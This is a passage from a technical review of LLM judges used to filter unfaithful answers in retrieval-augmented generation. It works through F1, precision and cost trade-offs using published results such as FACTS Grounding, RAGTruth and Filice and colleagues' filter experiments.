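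Telling the large models to abstain was simpler than using a judge and worked nearly as well. When the plain prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer, Qwen 72B reached 71.8 and Llama 70B reached 69.8 without a judge. The same instruction pushed all four smaller models below their unfiltered scores. A version with worked examples and reasoning did better, and for Qwen it came within 0.2 points of the best judge. With a strong generator, the main advantage of a separate judge may therefore be its adjustable threshold, since a model that abstains by itself offers only one balance of precision and recall.

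### Checking the answer or only the passages

A system can also check the passages before it writes an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient. A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

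Checking only the passages can't catch cases where the model misreads good ones. In the 100-question example, the passages lack the answers to 20 questions, and the model gets another 20 wrong even though the passages contain the answer. A perfect check of the passages would withhold only the first 20 answers and release the other 80, of which 60 are faithful, for an F1 of 0.75. The judge in the example releases some unfaithful answers and withholds some faithful ones, but it still reaches 0.761 because it can also catch misreadings.

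Filice and colleagues found the same order in practice. Checking the answer gave a higher F1 than checking the passages for every model and prompt. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the choice of threshold, was also higher in all 36 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Part of this advantage may come from the checker, because the four smaller generators checked the passages themselves while a specialised entailment model checked their answers. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B did both checks themselves, so their comparison is fairer. The advantage was 0.6 points for Llama and, depending on the prompt, 3.0 or 4.2 points for Qwen.

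Checking the answer was even a better predictor of whether the passages were sufficient than the check designed for that purpose, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. A possible reason is that testing a proposed answer against a text is easier than working out whether the text contains any answer.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) is evidence against checking only the retrieved passages. It compares 122 system configurations on 56 queries each. Average faithfulness was 0.691 with no check and 0.692 with Corrective RAG, which grades the retrieved documents before the model answers. It was 0.760 with Self-RAG, in which the model also critiques its own output, and 0.811 with Speculative RAG, in which one model drafts several answers and another selects among them. These Ragas scores come from an LLM judge, so they may favour systems that choose answers by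 similar criteria.

The check that needs the least computation uses the search engine's own relevance scores. In *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), the top passage's score predicted whether the answer would be correct hardly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.513. With one search model, a system that answered only the tenth of questions with the highest scores was right 39.1% of the time, 26 points less than if it had answered every question. When the system instead selected from the same questions using a measure of how the scores were spread over the top 25 passages, it was right 76.8% of the time.

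Joren and colleagues advise against withholding every answer with insufficient context, because the models they tested were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, for example to yes-or-no questions, and others relied on information from the model's training. They are correct but mostly unfaithful to the source, so a strict faithfulness filter should withhold them. For systems that aim at correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's stated confidence in a simple regression. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by up to 10 percentage points. There was no improvement for Gemma 27B on the hardest dataset, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

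Filice and colleagues repeated this experiment with a check of the answer in place of the sufficiency rating. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. For Llama 8B on Natural Questions, this area was 67.3 with the model's confidence alone, 70.1 with the sufficiency rating added and 74.3 with the answer check added. The answer check improved on confidence alone in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The sufficiency rating raised the results of Llama 8B and Llama 70B but lowered those of Llama 3B and both Falcon models by up to 2.8 points. However, the sufficiency prompt as printed has its two definitions swapped, so "sufficient" is defined as documents that are not sufficient. Its worked examples are correct, but the error may have made the sufficiency rating less effective.

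### What an F1 at the best threshold shows

For every filter with an adjustable score, Filice and colleagues tried all thresholds and reported the highest F1. One of those thresholds releases every answer, so a filter could hardly do worse than unfiltered output, even if its scores were meaningless. Dual Generation, which compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the passages, comes close to this case. With the plain prompt, it scored within 0.3 points of unfiltered output for all six models, and the same for three.

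The size of the gains in the table therefore matters more than their direction, which proves little. A gain of four points means that the judge's scores separate faithful from unfaithful answers and that some threshold uses this to improve F1, but an operator might not have picked that threshold in advance. Choosing the threshold afterwards probably gives only a small advantage when the new questions resemble the old ones, because each set has thousands of questions and there is only one number to choose. The advantage could be much larger when an operator applies a threshold from one collection to another.

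The gains also vary by question set. For Llama 70B with the reasoning prompt, F1 rose from about 68 to 72 on Natural Questions and from 51 to 59 on BioASQ. For Falcon 10B, F1 on BioASQ rose from 52 to 53, well within the margin of error.

### Replacing the withheld answers

In the replacement experiments, the researchers set the threshold on four fifths of the questions and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts, so they never tested a threshold on the questions used to choose it. In the first experiment, the model answered again from memory whenever the judge rejected its original answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping every answer from the reasoning prompt.

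| Model | BioASQ | Natural Questions | NoMIRACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3B | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Falcon 10B | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3B | +2.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | +3.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 70B | +10.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 72B | +8.1 | 0.0 | +1.4 |

The final accuracies listed elsewhere in the paper imply smaller gains on BioASQ for the two largest models, about 8.7 and 6.5 points. The gains are still concentrated on BioASQ, where half the questions lack support, and in models large enough to have memorized some biomedical answers. On the other two sets, the passages are usually good, and a second answer from memory is seldom better than the first. Even on BioASQ, Llama 3B did best when the system replaced about half of its answers, and it did worse than with no replacement once the share passed 70%.

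Accuracy here means agreement with the reference answer, so these figures say nothing about how many of the final answers were faithful.

In the same experiment, with Llama 70B on BioASQ, checking the passages raised accuracy by 17.6 points on the unanswerable questions but lowered it by 2.8 points on the answerable ones, where it discarded good answers. Checking the answer raised accuracy on both, by 14.7 points on the unanswerable questions and 6.0 points on the answerable ones.

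In the second experiment, the system could send a fifth of the questions from Falcon 3B to the larger Llama 70B. On Natural Questions with the plain prompt, accuracy was 59.2% when that fifth was chosen at random and 64.5% when the judge chose it. Llama 70B alone scored 69.5%, so using it for the fifth chosen by the judge closed about three fifths of the gap between the two models. On NoMIRACL, the same setup with Falcon 10B and the reasoning prompt reached 77.8%, slightly more than the 76.1% that Llama 70B scored alone.

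Results on questions with missing support may not carry over to ordinary hallucinations. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a verifier on questions whose evidence they had removed or whose answers they had altered. On new questions of this kind, the verifier had a macro-F1 of 0.91, against 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge. On HaluBench, which they used to represent natural hallucinations, GPT-4o did better, with an F1 of 0.74 at finding unsafe answers, against 0.33 for the verifier. BioASQ's unanswerable half is also artificially constructed, so the 10-point gain is weaker evidence about a deployed system than its size suggests.

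### When a better filter makes a better system

Filice and colleagues support these experiments with a theorem. A released answer has a utility of 1 if it is correct and supported, and 0 otherwise. Let f be the average utility of the fallback, ρ the share of questions that are answerable, P precision and R recall. Faithful released answers then make up ρR of all questions, and released answers of any kind make up ρR/P. The fallback handles the rest, so the utility of the whole system is

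U = ρR + (1 − ρR/P) × f

According to the theorem, a filter with higher precision and higher recall than another gives a higher U when both use the same fallback. This holds only if precision is greater than f, a condition the theorem doesn't state. If the fallback is right more often than the released answers, releasing more answers lowers U.

The theorem compares one filter with another, not filtering with no filtering, because a filter can gain precision over unfiltered output but cannot gain recall from the same answers. The choice of whether to filter depends on U. In the 100-question example, U is 0.60 without the judge and 0.54 + 0.38f with it, so filtering raises U if the fallback's value, f, is above 0.16, the share of withheld answers that are faithful (6 of 38). If the fallback is "I don't know", f is the value the operator places on an honest non-answer, where a wrong answer is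 worth 0 and a faithful one 1. An operator who considers a non-answer as bad as a wrong answer would be better off without the filter.

The theorem also assumes independence, meaning the fallback does equally well on questions whose answers the judge releases and on those whose answers it withholds. This is exactly true of a fixed reply such as "I don't know". It was roughly true of answers from memory in the one case plotted, Llama 3B on BioASQ. The assumption could be badly wrong if both the search and the model's memory fail on obscure questions.

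The researchers constructed an extreme case in which the filter with much higher precision and recall produces a slightly less accurate system. Both filters check the same answers. The first has precision and recall of 99%, but it releases answers only where the fallback would also have been right, and leaves the fallback with questions it cannot answer. That system gets 49.5% of questions right. The second has precision and recall of 1%, but it sends the fallback every question that the fallback can answer, and its system gets 50.5% right.

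### Sending answers back and cutting claims

Several systems from 2026 return a rejected answer to the model that wrote it. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) does this for questions whose answers are entries in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Its judge is a small classifier trained on the graph around each proposed answer, and the system gives the model a list of the flagged answers. The model had a lot to correct, since between 46% and 63% of its original responses in the three test sets were wrong. Revision raised the F1 of the final answers by 13.0 to 14.5 points.

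Retries have improved accuracy less when the first answers were better. In *Show Your Work* (2026), small models answered questions about company filings and tried once more after an automatic checker told them which check an answer had failed. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 82.7% to 84.5%, but its confident wrong answers stayed at 36 in 1,000. In *DTScribe* (2026), which extracts descriptions of digital twins from text, a judge loop improved accuracy by about 2% on average but increased processing time from 318 to 905 seconds. The researchers advise against using the loop when speed matters.

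*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) describes a verifier that uses a complete list of the relevant facts to report omissions as well as errors. Correcting answers with this feedback raised the precision of gpt-5.4-mini from 0.640 to 0.881. A rule-based verifier also measured that result, so some of the gain may reflect answers that fit the rules better. Few faithfulness judges could use this method, because retrieved passages do not come with a list of everything the answer should include.

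Another option is to remove the unsupported claims and release the rest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a version with a statistical guarantee. For each of a set of labelled answers, the method finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th-lowest of these thresholds. If new answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, there is at least a 90% chance that all the remaining claims in an answer are true.

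An empty answer meets this target automatically, and at strict targets the method left many answers empty or too thin to be useful. The guarantee also depended heavily on how closely the new answers matched the old, labelled ones. When the researchers replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones, the share of answers with only true claims fell well below the target. Adding similar false claims to the labelled answers restored that share but left far more answers empty.

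### A judge with no source to check against

The most striking gain in precision comes from a different task, filling gaps in a knowledge base, such as the countries that border a given country or the winners of an award. In *Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025), Qwen3 8B proposed entries and then rated each one from 0 to 100, three times. The filter kept entries with an average of at least 50. Precision rose from 0.101 to 0.438, while recall fell only from 0.310 to 0.305. F1 more than doubled, from 0.152 to 0.360.

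This judge had no source text. It checked whether the entries were true, using the same memory that had produced them, so its results are weak evidence of how well a judge compares an answer with a document. Precision before filtering was also unusually low, at about 10%. Some of the bad entries came from the step that extracted names from the model's replies. With only fixed text patterns for that step, precision reached 0.268 and recall 0.300 without any judge. The sample was also small, at 100 entity-relation pairs. Even so, the model clearly rejected many of its own errors while losing almost no correct answers.

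Filtering with fixed rules can also raise precision. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) describes a filter that removes a proposed answer if it is the wrong type or if the question excludes it. On a biomedical knowledge graph, the filter raised precision from 0.41 to 0.66 and left recall unchanged. Recall held up even after the researchers deleted a tenth of the relevant links, because the filter removes an answer only when the graph conflicts with it, not when evidence is missing. A faithfulness filter has to be stricter, because it must also withhold claims that the source doesn't mention.

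## The case for caution: unfiltered output is a strong baseline

Filtering helps less when most answers are already faithful, because there are few errors to remove and many good answers the filter could wrongly reject. Cheng and colleagues compared thirteen combinations of judge and prompt with human ratings of 320 responses to FACTS Grounding requests. As filters, eleven of the thirteen would have had a lower F1 than releasing every response.

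### Thirteen judges against no judge

The published table leaves out unfiltered output, but its percentages fit 252 faithful responses and 68 unfaithful ones. Releasing all 320 gives a precision of 78.8%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of

2 × 252 / (2 × 252 + 68) = 0.881

Here are six of the thirteen combinations, with the counts worked out in the same way:

| Judge and prompt | Unfaithful withheld (of 68) | Faithful withheld (of 252) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
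|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 100% | 0.881 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first prompt | 10 | 3 | 81.1% | 98.8% | 0.891 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first prompt | 23 | 19 | 83.8% | 92.5% | 0.879 |
| GPT-5, first prompt | 19 | 18 | 82.7% | 92.9% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second prompt | 33 | 42 | 85.7% | 83.3% | 0.845 |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 46 | 69 | 89.3% | 72.6% | 0.801 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first prompt | 19 | 54 | 80.2% | 78.6% | 0.794 |

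The combination with the highest F1, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first prompt, catches just 10 of the 68 unfaithful responses. Only one other combination beats unfiltered output, and it is one of two rows labeled Gemini 2.5 Flash with the first prompt. It withholds 9 unfaithful responses and 7 faithful ones, and one more false rejection would have put it below unfiltered output.

GPT-5 with the second prompt releases 183 faithful responses and 22 unfaithful ones. It removes two thirds of the unfaithful responses, but its F1 is 0.08 lower than with no filter.

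van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, would take such a result seriously. They proved that among classifiers that ignore their input, the one that labels everything positive has the highest expected F1. In their view, any useful model should beat this baseline, even if its developers tuned it for some other measure, and they call failing to do so "a major warning sign".

That warning seems too strong for GPT-5. If it had withheld 115 responses at random, it would have caught about 24 unfaithful ones instead of 46, and its F1 would have been about 0.71. Its balanced accuracy is 70%, the highest of the thirteen, compared with 50% for guessing. The warning fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet better. Only 26% of the responses it withheld were unfaithful, compared with 21% of all responses, so it did little better than chance.

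The earlier test by Jacovi and colleagues had similar results. Their percentages correspond to 344 faithful and 62 unfaithful responses (four more than the 402 they state), so unfiltered output has an F1 of 0.917. Four of their 21 combinations of judge model and prompt beat it. The best was Gemini 1.5 Pro with the strict prompt that asks for excerpts, which withheld 27 of the 62 unfaithful responses and 18 of the 344 faithful ones, for an F1 of 0.925. An operator might want this filter, unlike the one that caught 10 of 68 unfaithful responses.

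Both teams built their judges to score models, not to filter answers. In a model's overall score, wrongly accepted answers can partly cancel out wrongly rejected ones. They don't cancel fully here. GPT-5 with the second prompt accepted 64% of the 320 responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 77%, while the human raters accepted 79%.

### Choosing a judge by macro-F1

Cheng and colleagues selected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both with the second prompt, because these had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores). They don't explain why they used this measure, but ordinary F1 and accuracy would have been worse choices. Both favour Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first prompt, which accepts 96% of responses and so could hardly separate good models from bad ones on a leaderboard.

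Macro-F1 penalises such leniency. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of zero on the unfaithful class, so its macro-F1 on these responses is only 44%. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first prompt gets 57% and drops to ninth place. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) explains that although macro-F1 appears to weight all classes equally, it gives more weight to performance on rare ones, which here means the unfaithful answers that a filter is meant to catch.

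Macro-F1 still does not show how strict a judge should be, because that depends on how many faithful responses one is willing to withhold to stop an unfaithful one. The two winners scored 65.3% and 65.2%, but GPT-5 stopped 13 more unfaithful responses than Gemini 2.5 Flash and withheld 27 more faithful ones.

Changing only the prompt can make an even larger difference. Cheng and colleagues describe their second prompt as a slightly modified version of the first. With the first prompt, GPT-5 released 283 responses, 49 of them unfaithful, and withheld 18 faithful ones. With the second, it released 205, 22 of them unfaithful, and withheld 69 faithful ones. The change stopped 27 more unfaithful responses but also withheld 51 more faithful ones.

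The second prompt affected other models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro became somewhat stricter, releasing 247 responses instead of 278, but Gemini 2.0 Flash became less strict, releasing 300 instead of 273. An operator who replaces the judge model but keeps the prompt therefore can't assume that the filter will stay equally strict.

### When a filter raises F1

A short calculation shows why so many of these judges lose to no filter. Let

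- u be the share of answers that are unfaithful before filtering,
- c be the share of unfaithful answers that the filter catches, and
- r be the false rejection rate, the share of faithful answers that it withholds.

As a share of all answers, the filter then releases (1 − u)(1 − r) faithful ones, with u(1 − c) false acceptances and (1 − u)r false rejections. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

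F1 with the filter = 2(1 − u)(1 − r) / (2 − u − (1 − u)r − uc)

Without a filter, r and c are both zero, so

F1 without it = 2(1 − u) / (2 − u)

The first is larger than the second when (1 − r)(2 − u) > 2 − u − (1 − u)r − uc. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

r < u × c

A filter raises F1 exactly when its false rejection rate is below the unfaithful share times the share of unfaithful answers it catches.

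In the FACTS test, u is 68/320, or 21.25%. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first prompt has an r of 1.2% and a c of 14.7%. The product of u and c is 3.1%, which is higher than r, so this filter raises F1. GPT-5 with the second prompt has an r of 27.4% and a c of 67.6%. The product is 14.4%, which is lower than r, so this filter lowers F1. No judge with that false rejection rate could raise F1 on these responses, because even a judge that caught every error would need an r below 21.25%.

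In terms of counts, a filter raises F1 if the ratio of faithful to unfaithful answers it withholds is below the base rate. With a base rate of 79%, it must withhold fewer than 0.79 faithful answers for each unfaithful one. GPT-5 with the second prompt withholds 1.5. Since the base rate is never above 100%, a filter that withholds as many faithful answers as unfaithful ones cannot raise F1. False rejections hurt F1 more than false acceptances because both count equally in the denominator, but a false rejection also removes a faithful answer from the numerator.

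Dividing r by c gives the unfaithful share at which a filter breaks even. The last filter in this table comes from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a paper from 2026:

| Filter | False rejection rate (r) | Unfaithful answers caught (c) | F1 rises if the unfaithful share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first prompt | 1.2% | 14.7% | 8% |
| GPT-5, first prompt | 7.1% | 27.9% | 26% |
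| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second prompt | 16.7% | 48.5% | 34% |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 27.4% | 67.6% | 40% |
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 10.0% | 78.5% | 13% |

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained an older model, Llama-2-13B, on part of the RAGTruth corpus and tested it on another 2,700 responses. The model caught 740 of the 943 unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 faithful ones. Used as a filter, it would raise precision from 65% to 89% and F1 from 0.788 to 0.893. It helps that the model was trained on responses like those in the test, and that 35% of the test responses were unfaithful, so there was a lot to remove.

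The share of unfaithful answers depends heavily on the model that writes them. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 4.4% of GPT-4's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. If the trained detector's error rates stayed the same, filtering with it would raise F1 for Llama's responses and lower F1 for GPT-4's.

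Those are old models, but newer systems also vary. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports hallucinations in 8.3% of GPT-5's answers on one set of legal questions and 20.1% on another. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates a rate of 21.9% for a deployed financial service. Assessors had flagged 960 of the service's 2,265 responses as errors, and experts confirmed 224 of the 434 they inspected as hallucinations. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the inspected errors were typical, and 11 of the 224 were false refusals rather than unsupported claims.

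At rates between 8% and 22%, GPT-5 with the second FACTS prompt would lower F1 on all three. The RAGTruth detector would raise F1 on two of them if it worked as well on legal and financial text, which is doubtful.

The base rate also explains much of the apparent conflict with Filice and colleagues, whose filters raised F1 for every model. Their generators made many more mistakes, with unfiltered scores between 0.37 and 0.68. Filice and colleagues also reported each filter at its best threshold, whereas the FACTS judges answered only yes or no and had no threshold to tune to the responses.

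### Precision when most answers are faithful

A filter's precision depends on the base rate as well as on its two error rates. If b is the base rate,

precision = b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − c))

The table applies this to GPT-5 with the second prompt, assuming that its error rates stay the same throughout.

| Faithful before filtering | Faithful among released answers | Unfaithful among withheld answers | Good answers lost per bad answer stopped |
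|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 71% | 0.4 |
| 79% | 89% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 95% | 22% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 98% | 12% | 7.7 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 2.4% | 40 |

Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are faithful, and the filter withholds 34 of the 50 unfaithful answers along with 260 faithful ones. The filter removes about two thirds of the errors and raises precision from 95% to about 98%. But it also leaves 29% of users without an answer, and only about one in nine of the withheld answers is unfaithful.

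Assuming constant error rates may overstate the filter's benefit. A model that is right 95% of the time probably makes subtler mistakes than one that is right 79% of the time, and a judge is more likely to miss them. The catch rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 68 unfaithful responses, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

### Evaluators that were almost always wrong

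*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where errors are rarer still. MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses 21 LLM evaluators to check its products' responses, each for one problem, such as mishandling a student's crisis, praising work excessively or writing above the student's grade level. The evaluators mostly assess safety and teaching quality, not faithfulness to a source, and their flags go to analysts instead of blocking the response, but a high base rate of good responses has the same effect.

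On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. They gave about 52,000 verdicts in all and raised a false alarm in less than 8% of them, but real failures were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered correct flags. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, only about one flag in twenty would have been correct.

The same thing happened in everyday use, where a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 failures that the evaluators had reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them. A vendor's upgrade to a judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the products had not changed.

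For most evaluators, the judge now checks a response up to three, four or five times, and the response fails only if it fails every check. Checking stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost low. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and writing and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure. Finally, it softened many of the instructions. Under some, doubtful cases now pass; under others, a single small lapse or a single checklist item is not enough to fail a response. For example, three or more phrases of strong praise used to fail a response even if it also corrected the student's work, but they no longer do so on their own.

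The new evaluators raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were correct, a precision of 49%. They also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written to test them.

The improvement is too large to be an accident, but the exact figures call for some caution. The team adjusted the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the result. It checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. It did not measure how many moderate failures the new evaluators miss. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for malformed or cut-off responses, which are easy to recognise. The evaluator closest to a faithfulness judge, which looks for ungrounded claims, went from flagging 4.15% of the cases to none. It still caught every severe example, but its precision on the test cases is undefined because it flagged none of them.

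Rohlfs and colleagues also warn that requiring every run to fail a response before blocking it would not suit front-line moderation, because one lenient run is enough to let a bad response through. A filter between a model and its users has the same problem. If a judge catches 80% of unfaithful answers in each run and the runs are independent, all three of three runs will catch only 51%. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss would be smaller, but so would the reduction in false alarms.

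### Replacing F1 with costs

MagicSchool decided that its analysts' time was worth more than a few borderline failures. An operator can make the same kind of decision explicit by assigning a cost to each error. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance, R the cost of a false rejection, and p the probability that an answer is faithful. Releasing the answer costs (1 − p)A on average and withholding it costs pR, so the operator should release it when

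p > A / (A + R)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.91. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The bank could lose more on larger payments, so it should be more certain before approving them. A hospital's chatbot could likewise use a higher threshold for answers about doses than for answers about visiting hours.

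Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so when all costs are measured from one baseline, refusing a good customer costs the same as refusing a bad one. For a filter, the reply "I don't know" is a convenient baseline. If that reply is worth 0, a faithful answer 1 and an unfaithful one −10, the threshold is again 10/11, or about 0.91.

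If a person reviews every withheld answer, withholding costs the same whether or not the answer was faithful. If a false acceptance costs as much as ten reviews, releasing an answer is cheaper when (1 − p) × 10 < 1, that is, when p, the probability that the answer is faithful, is above 0.9. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that choose from fixed options, tested this threshold on a Portuguese classification task. For one model, the average cost per item was 0.248 with the 0.9 threshold and 0.234 with a threshold fitted to labelled data.

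The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, which that model had. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a fixed cost threshold guarantees nothing if the probabilities are overconfident.

The same rule can apply to the model that writes the answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure gains nothing on average by answering.

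Maximising F1 leads to quite different thresholds. Lipton and colleagues proved that for calibrated probabilities, the threshold with the highest F1 is half of that highest F1. The reason is easiest to see when F1 is written as

F1 = 2 × faithful answers released / (all answers released + all faithful answers)

F1 is twice the number of faithful answers released, divided by the number of answers released plus the number of faithful answers generated. Releasing one more answer, with probability p of being faithful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold on p that maximizes F1 is never above 0.5. A filter tuned for F1 will therefore often release answers that are more likely to be unfaithful than faithful.

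The threshold that maximizes F1 also falls as the system gets worse. If a system can reach an F1 of 0.9, the best threshold is 0.45. If poor answers limit it to 0.6, the best threshold is 0.3. The good system would therefore withhold an answer with a 40% chance of being faithful, while the bad one would release it, which an operator who cares about harm to users has no reason to want.

The ranking of the FACTS judges also depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. The table gives each judge's weighted error total for the 320 responses, with a false rejection counting as 1.

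| Filter | False acceptance costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68 | 204 | 680 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first prompt | 61 | 177 | 583 |
| GPT-5, first prompt | 67 | 165 | 508 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second prompt | 77 | 147 | 392 |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 91 | 135 | 289 |

GPT-5 with the second prompt is the worst choice here when a false acceptance is as harmful as a false rejection, and the best when it is three or ten times as harmful. It rejects 1.5 faithful answers for each unfaithful one it stops, so it beats no filter once a false acceptance is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false rejection. If 95% of answers were already faithful, that threshold would be 7.7, and at 99% it would be 40.

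### A medical answer and a benchmark question

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, and the source context is the manufacturer's leaflet. An invented dose could injure the patient. If the chatbot withholds its answer, the patient can read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. An operator might reasonably judge an invented dose to be fifty times as bad as a withheld answer, which puts the threshold at 98%. But some patients who get no answer will guess, and patients whose chatbot refuses every fourth question may switch to one with no filter.

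A filter can also be strict because false rejections do little harm, as when it cleans a dataset whose creators can replace whatever it discards. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, built a benchmark of questions about financial, legal and patent documents. They had GPT-5 Nano filter the facts extracted from the documents and then the questions that another model wrote from those facts. They discarded any question that failed even one of five checks, including whether the evidence was sufficient for a clear answer.

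Eight researchers then judged 480 of the items the filters had processed by hand. The fact filter had discarded 51 of 163 good items and kept 8 of 77 flawed ones. The question filter had discarded 59 of 167 good items and kept 12 of 73 flawed ones. With good items as the positive class, both filters had a lower F1 than keeping everything, at 0.79 against 0.81 for facts and 0.75 against 0.82 for questions.

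Cho and Lee deliberately accept losing some good questions, because a flawed question makes the benchmark less valid. They report that 4.2% of flawed items slipped through, but they calculate this by dividing the 20 missed items by all 480 items. As a share of the 150 flawed items, it is 13%. The sample also contained equal numbers of items that had passed and failed, so the F1 scores apply to the sample and not to everything the model generated. Discarding good questions could also make the benchmark easier than intended if the filter tends to reject the harder ones.

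The harm from a false rejection also depends on what the system does with the rejected answer. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which responses of a clinical LLM system users will reject. User rejection is related to faithfulness but not the same. For withholding responses, the researchers set a threshold at which 88% of flags were correct, with only 3 false alarms in the test set. For showing a warning or starting a further check, they accepted many more false alarms to catch nearly all the problematic cases, since a user who sees an unnecessary warning still gets the response. An operator whose filter withholds too many good answers could likewise show the doubtful ones with a warning.

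### Faithful answers that say too little

Precision and recall count every faithful answer that the filter releases as a success, even if the answer is nearly worthless. For example, a faithfulness filter would release the reply that a company's revenue fell because it faced challenges.

A faithfulness filter is more likely to favor vague answers when the system retries rejected answers or keeps the best of several, because vague answers contain fewer claims for the judge to reject. On a leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by training their models to give evasive answers. Both FACTS papers therefore count as inaccurate any response that does not properly address the request.

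In the original version, three LLM judges make this check. Each lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance and compares the response with a baseline response. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. A response is ineligible only if all three find major issues. Disqualifying these responses lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

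The eligibility check is lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested the three judges on 450 labelled responses. They don't state which class is positive, but the figures fit the small drop in scores only if the positive class is the ineligible responses. On that reading, the judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible responses with the chosen prompts. Because all three must agree to disqualify a response, the combined check must have missed at least 81%, while wrongly disqualifying at most 5% of the eligible responses. A check this lenient keeps the leaderboard's focus on faithfulness and removes the worst evasions. An operator who wants useful answers as well as faithful ones would need a stricter check, which would add a second set of false rejections.

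## Setting the strictness: confidence scores, cheaper models and second judges

An operator who has decided how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection needs a judge that errs in about that proportion. Some favor a strong general-purpose model, because spotting an unsupported claim takes careful reading. Others argue that a small model built only to give verdicts does the job as well for a fraction of the price, as MiniCheck nearly did for single claims in 2024. The most direct comparison on whole answers uses the RAGTruth corpus, and it supports each view for some of the answers.

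### Early detectors on RAGTruth

Six models generated RAGTruth's responses: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised documents and turned structured data into prose. Niu and colleagues' annotators also labelled each error as evident or subtle, so researchers can check which kinds of error a judge misses, as well as how many.

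GPT-4-turbo, the extremely strict judge from the first section, would have an F1 of about 0.56 as a filter on the test responses, compared with 0.79 for releasing everything. Niu and colleagues found that a fairly small model trained on the RAGTruth corpus could compete with prompted GPT-4. The Llama-2-13B detector from the last section, also trained on RAGTruth, did clearly better than releasing everything.

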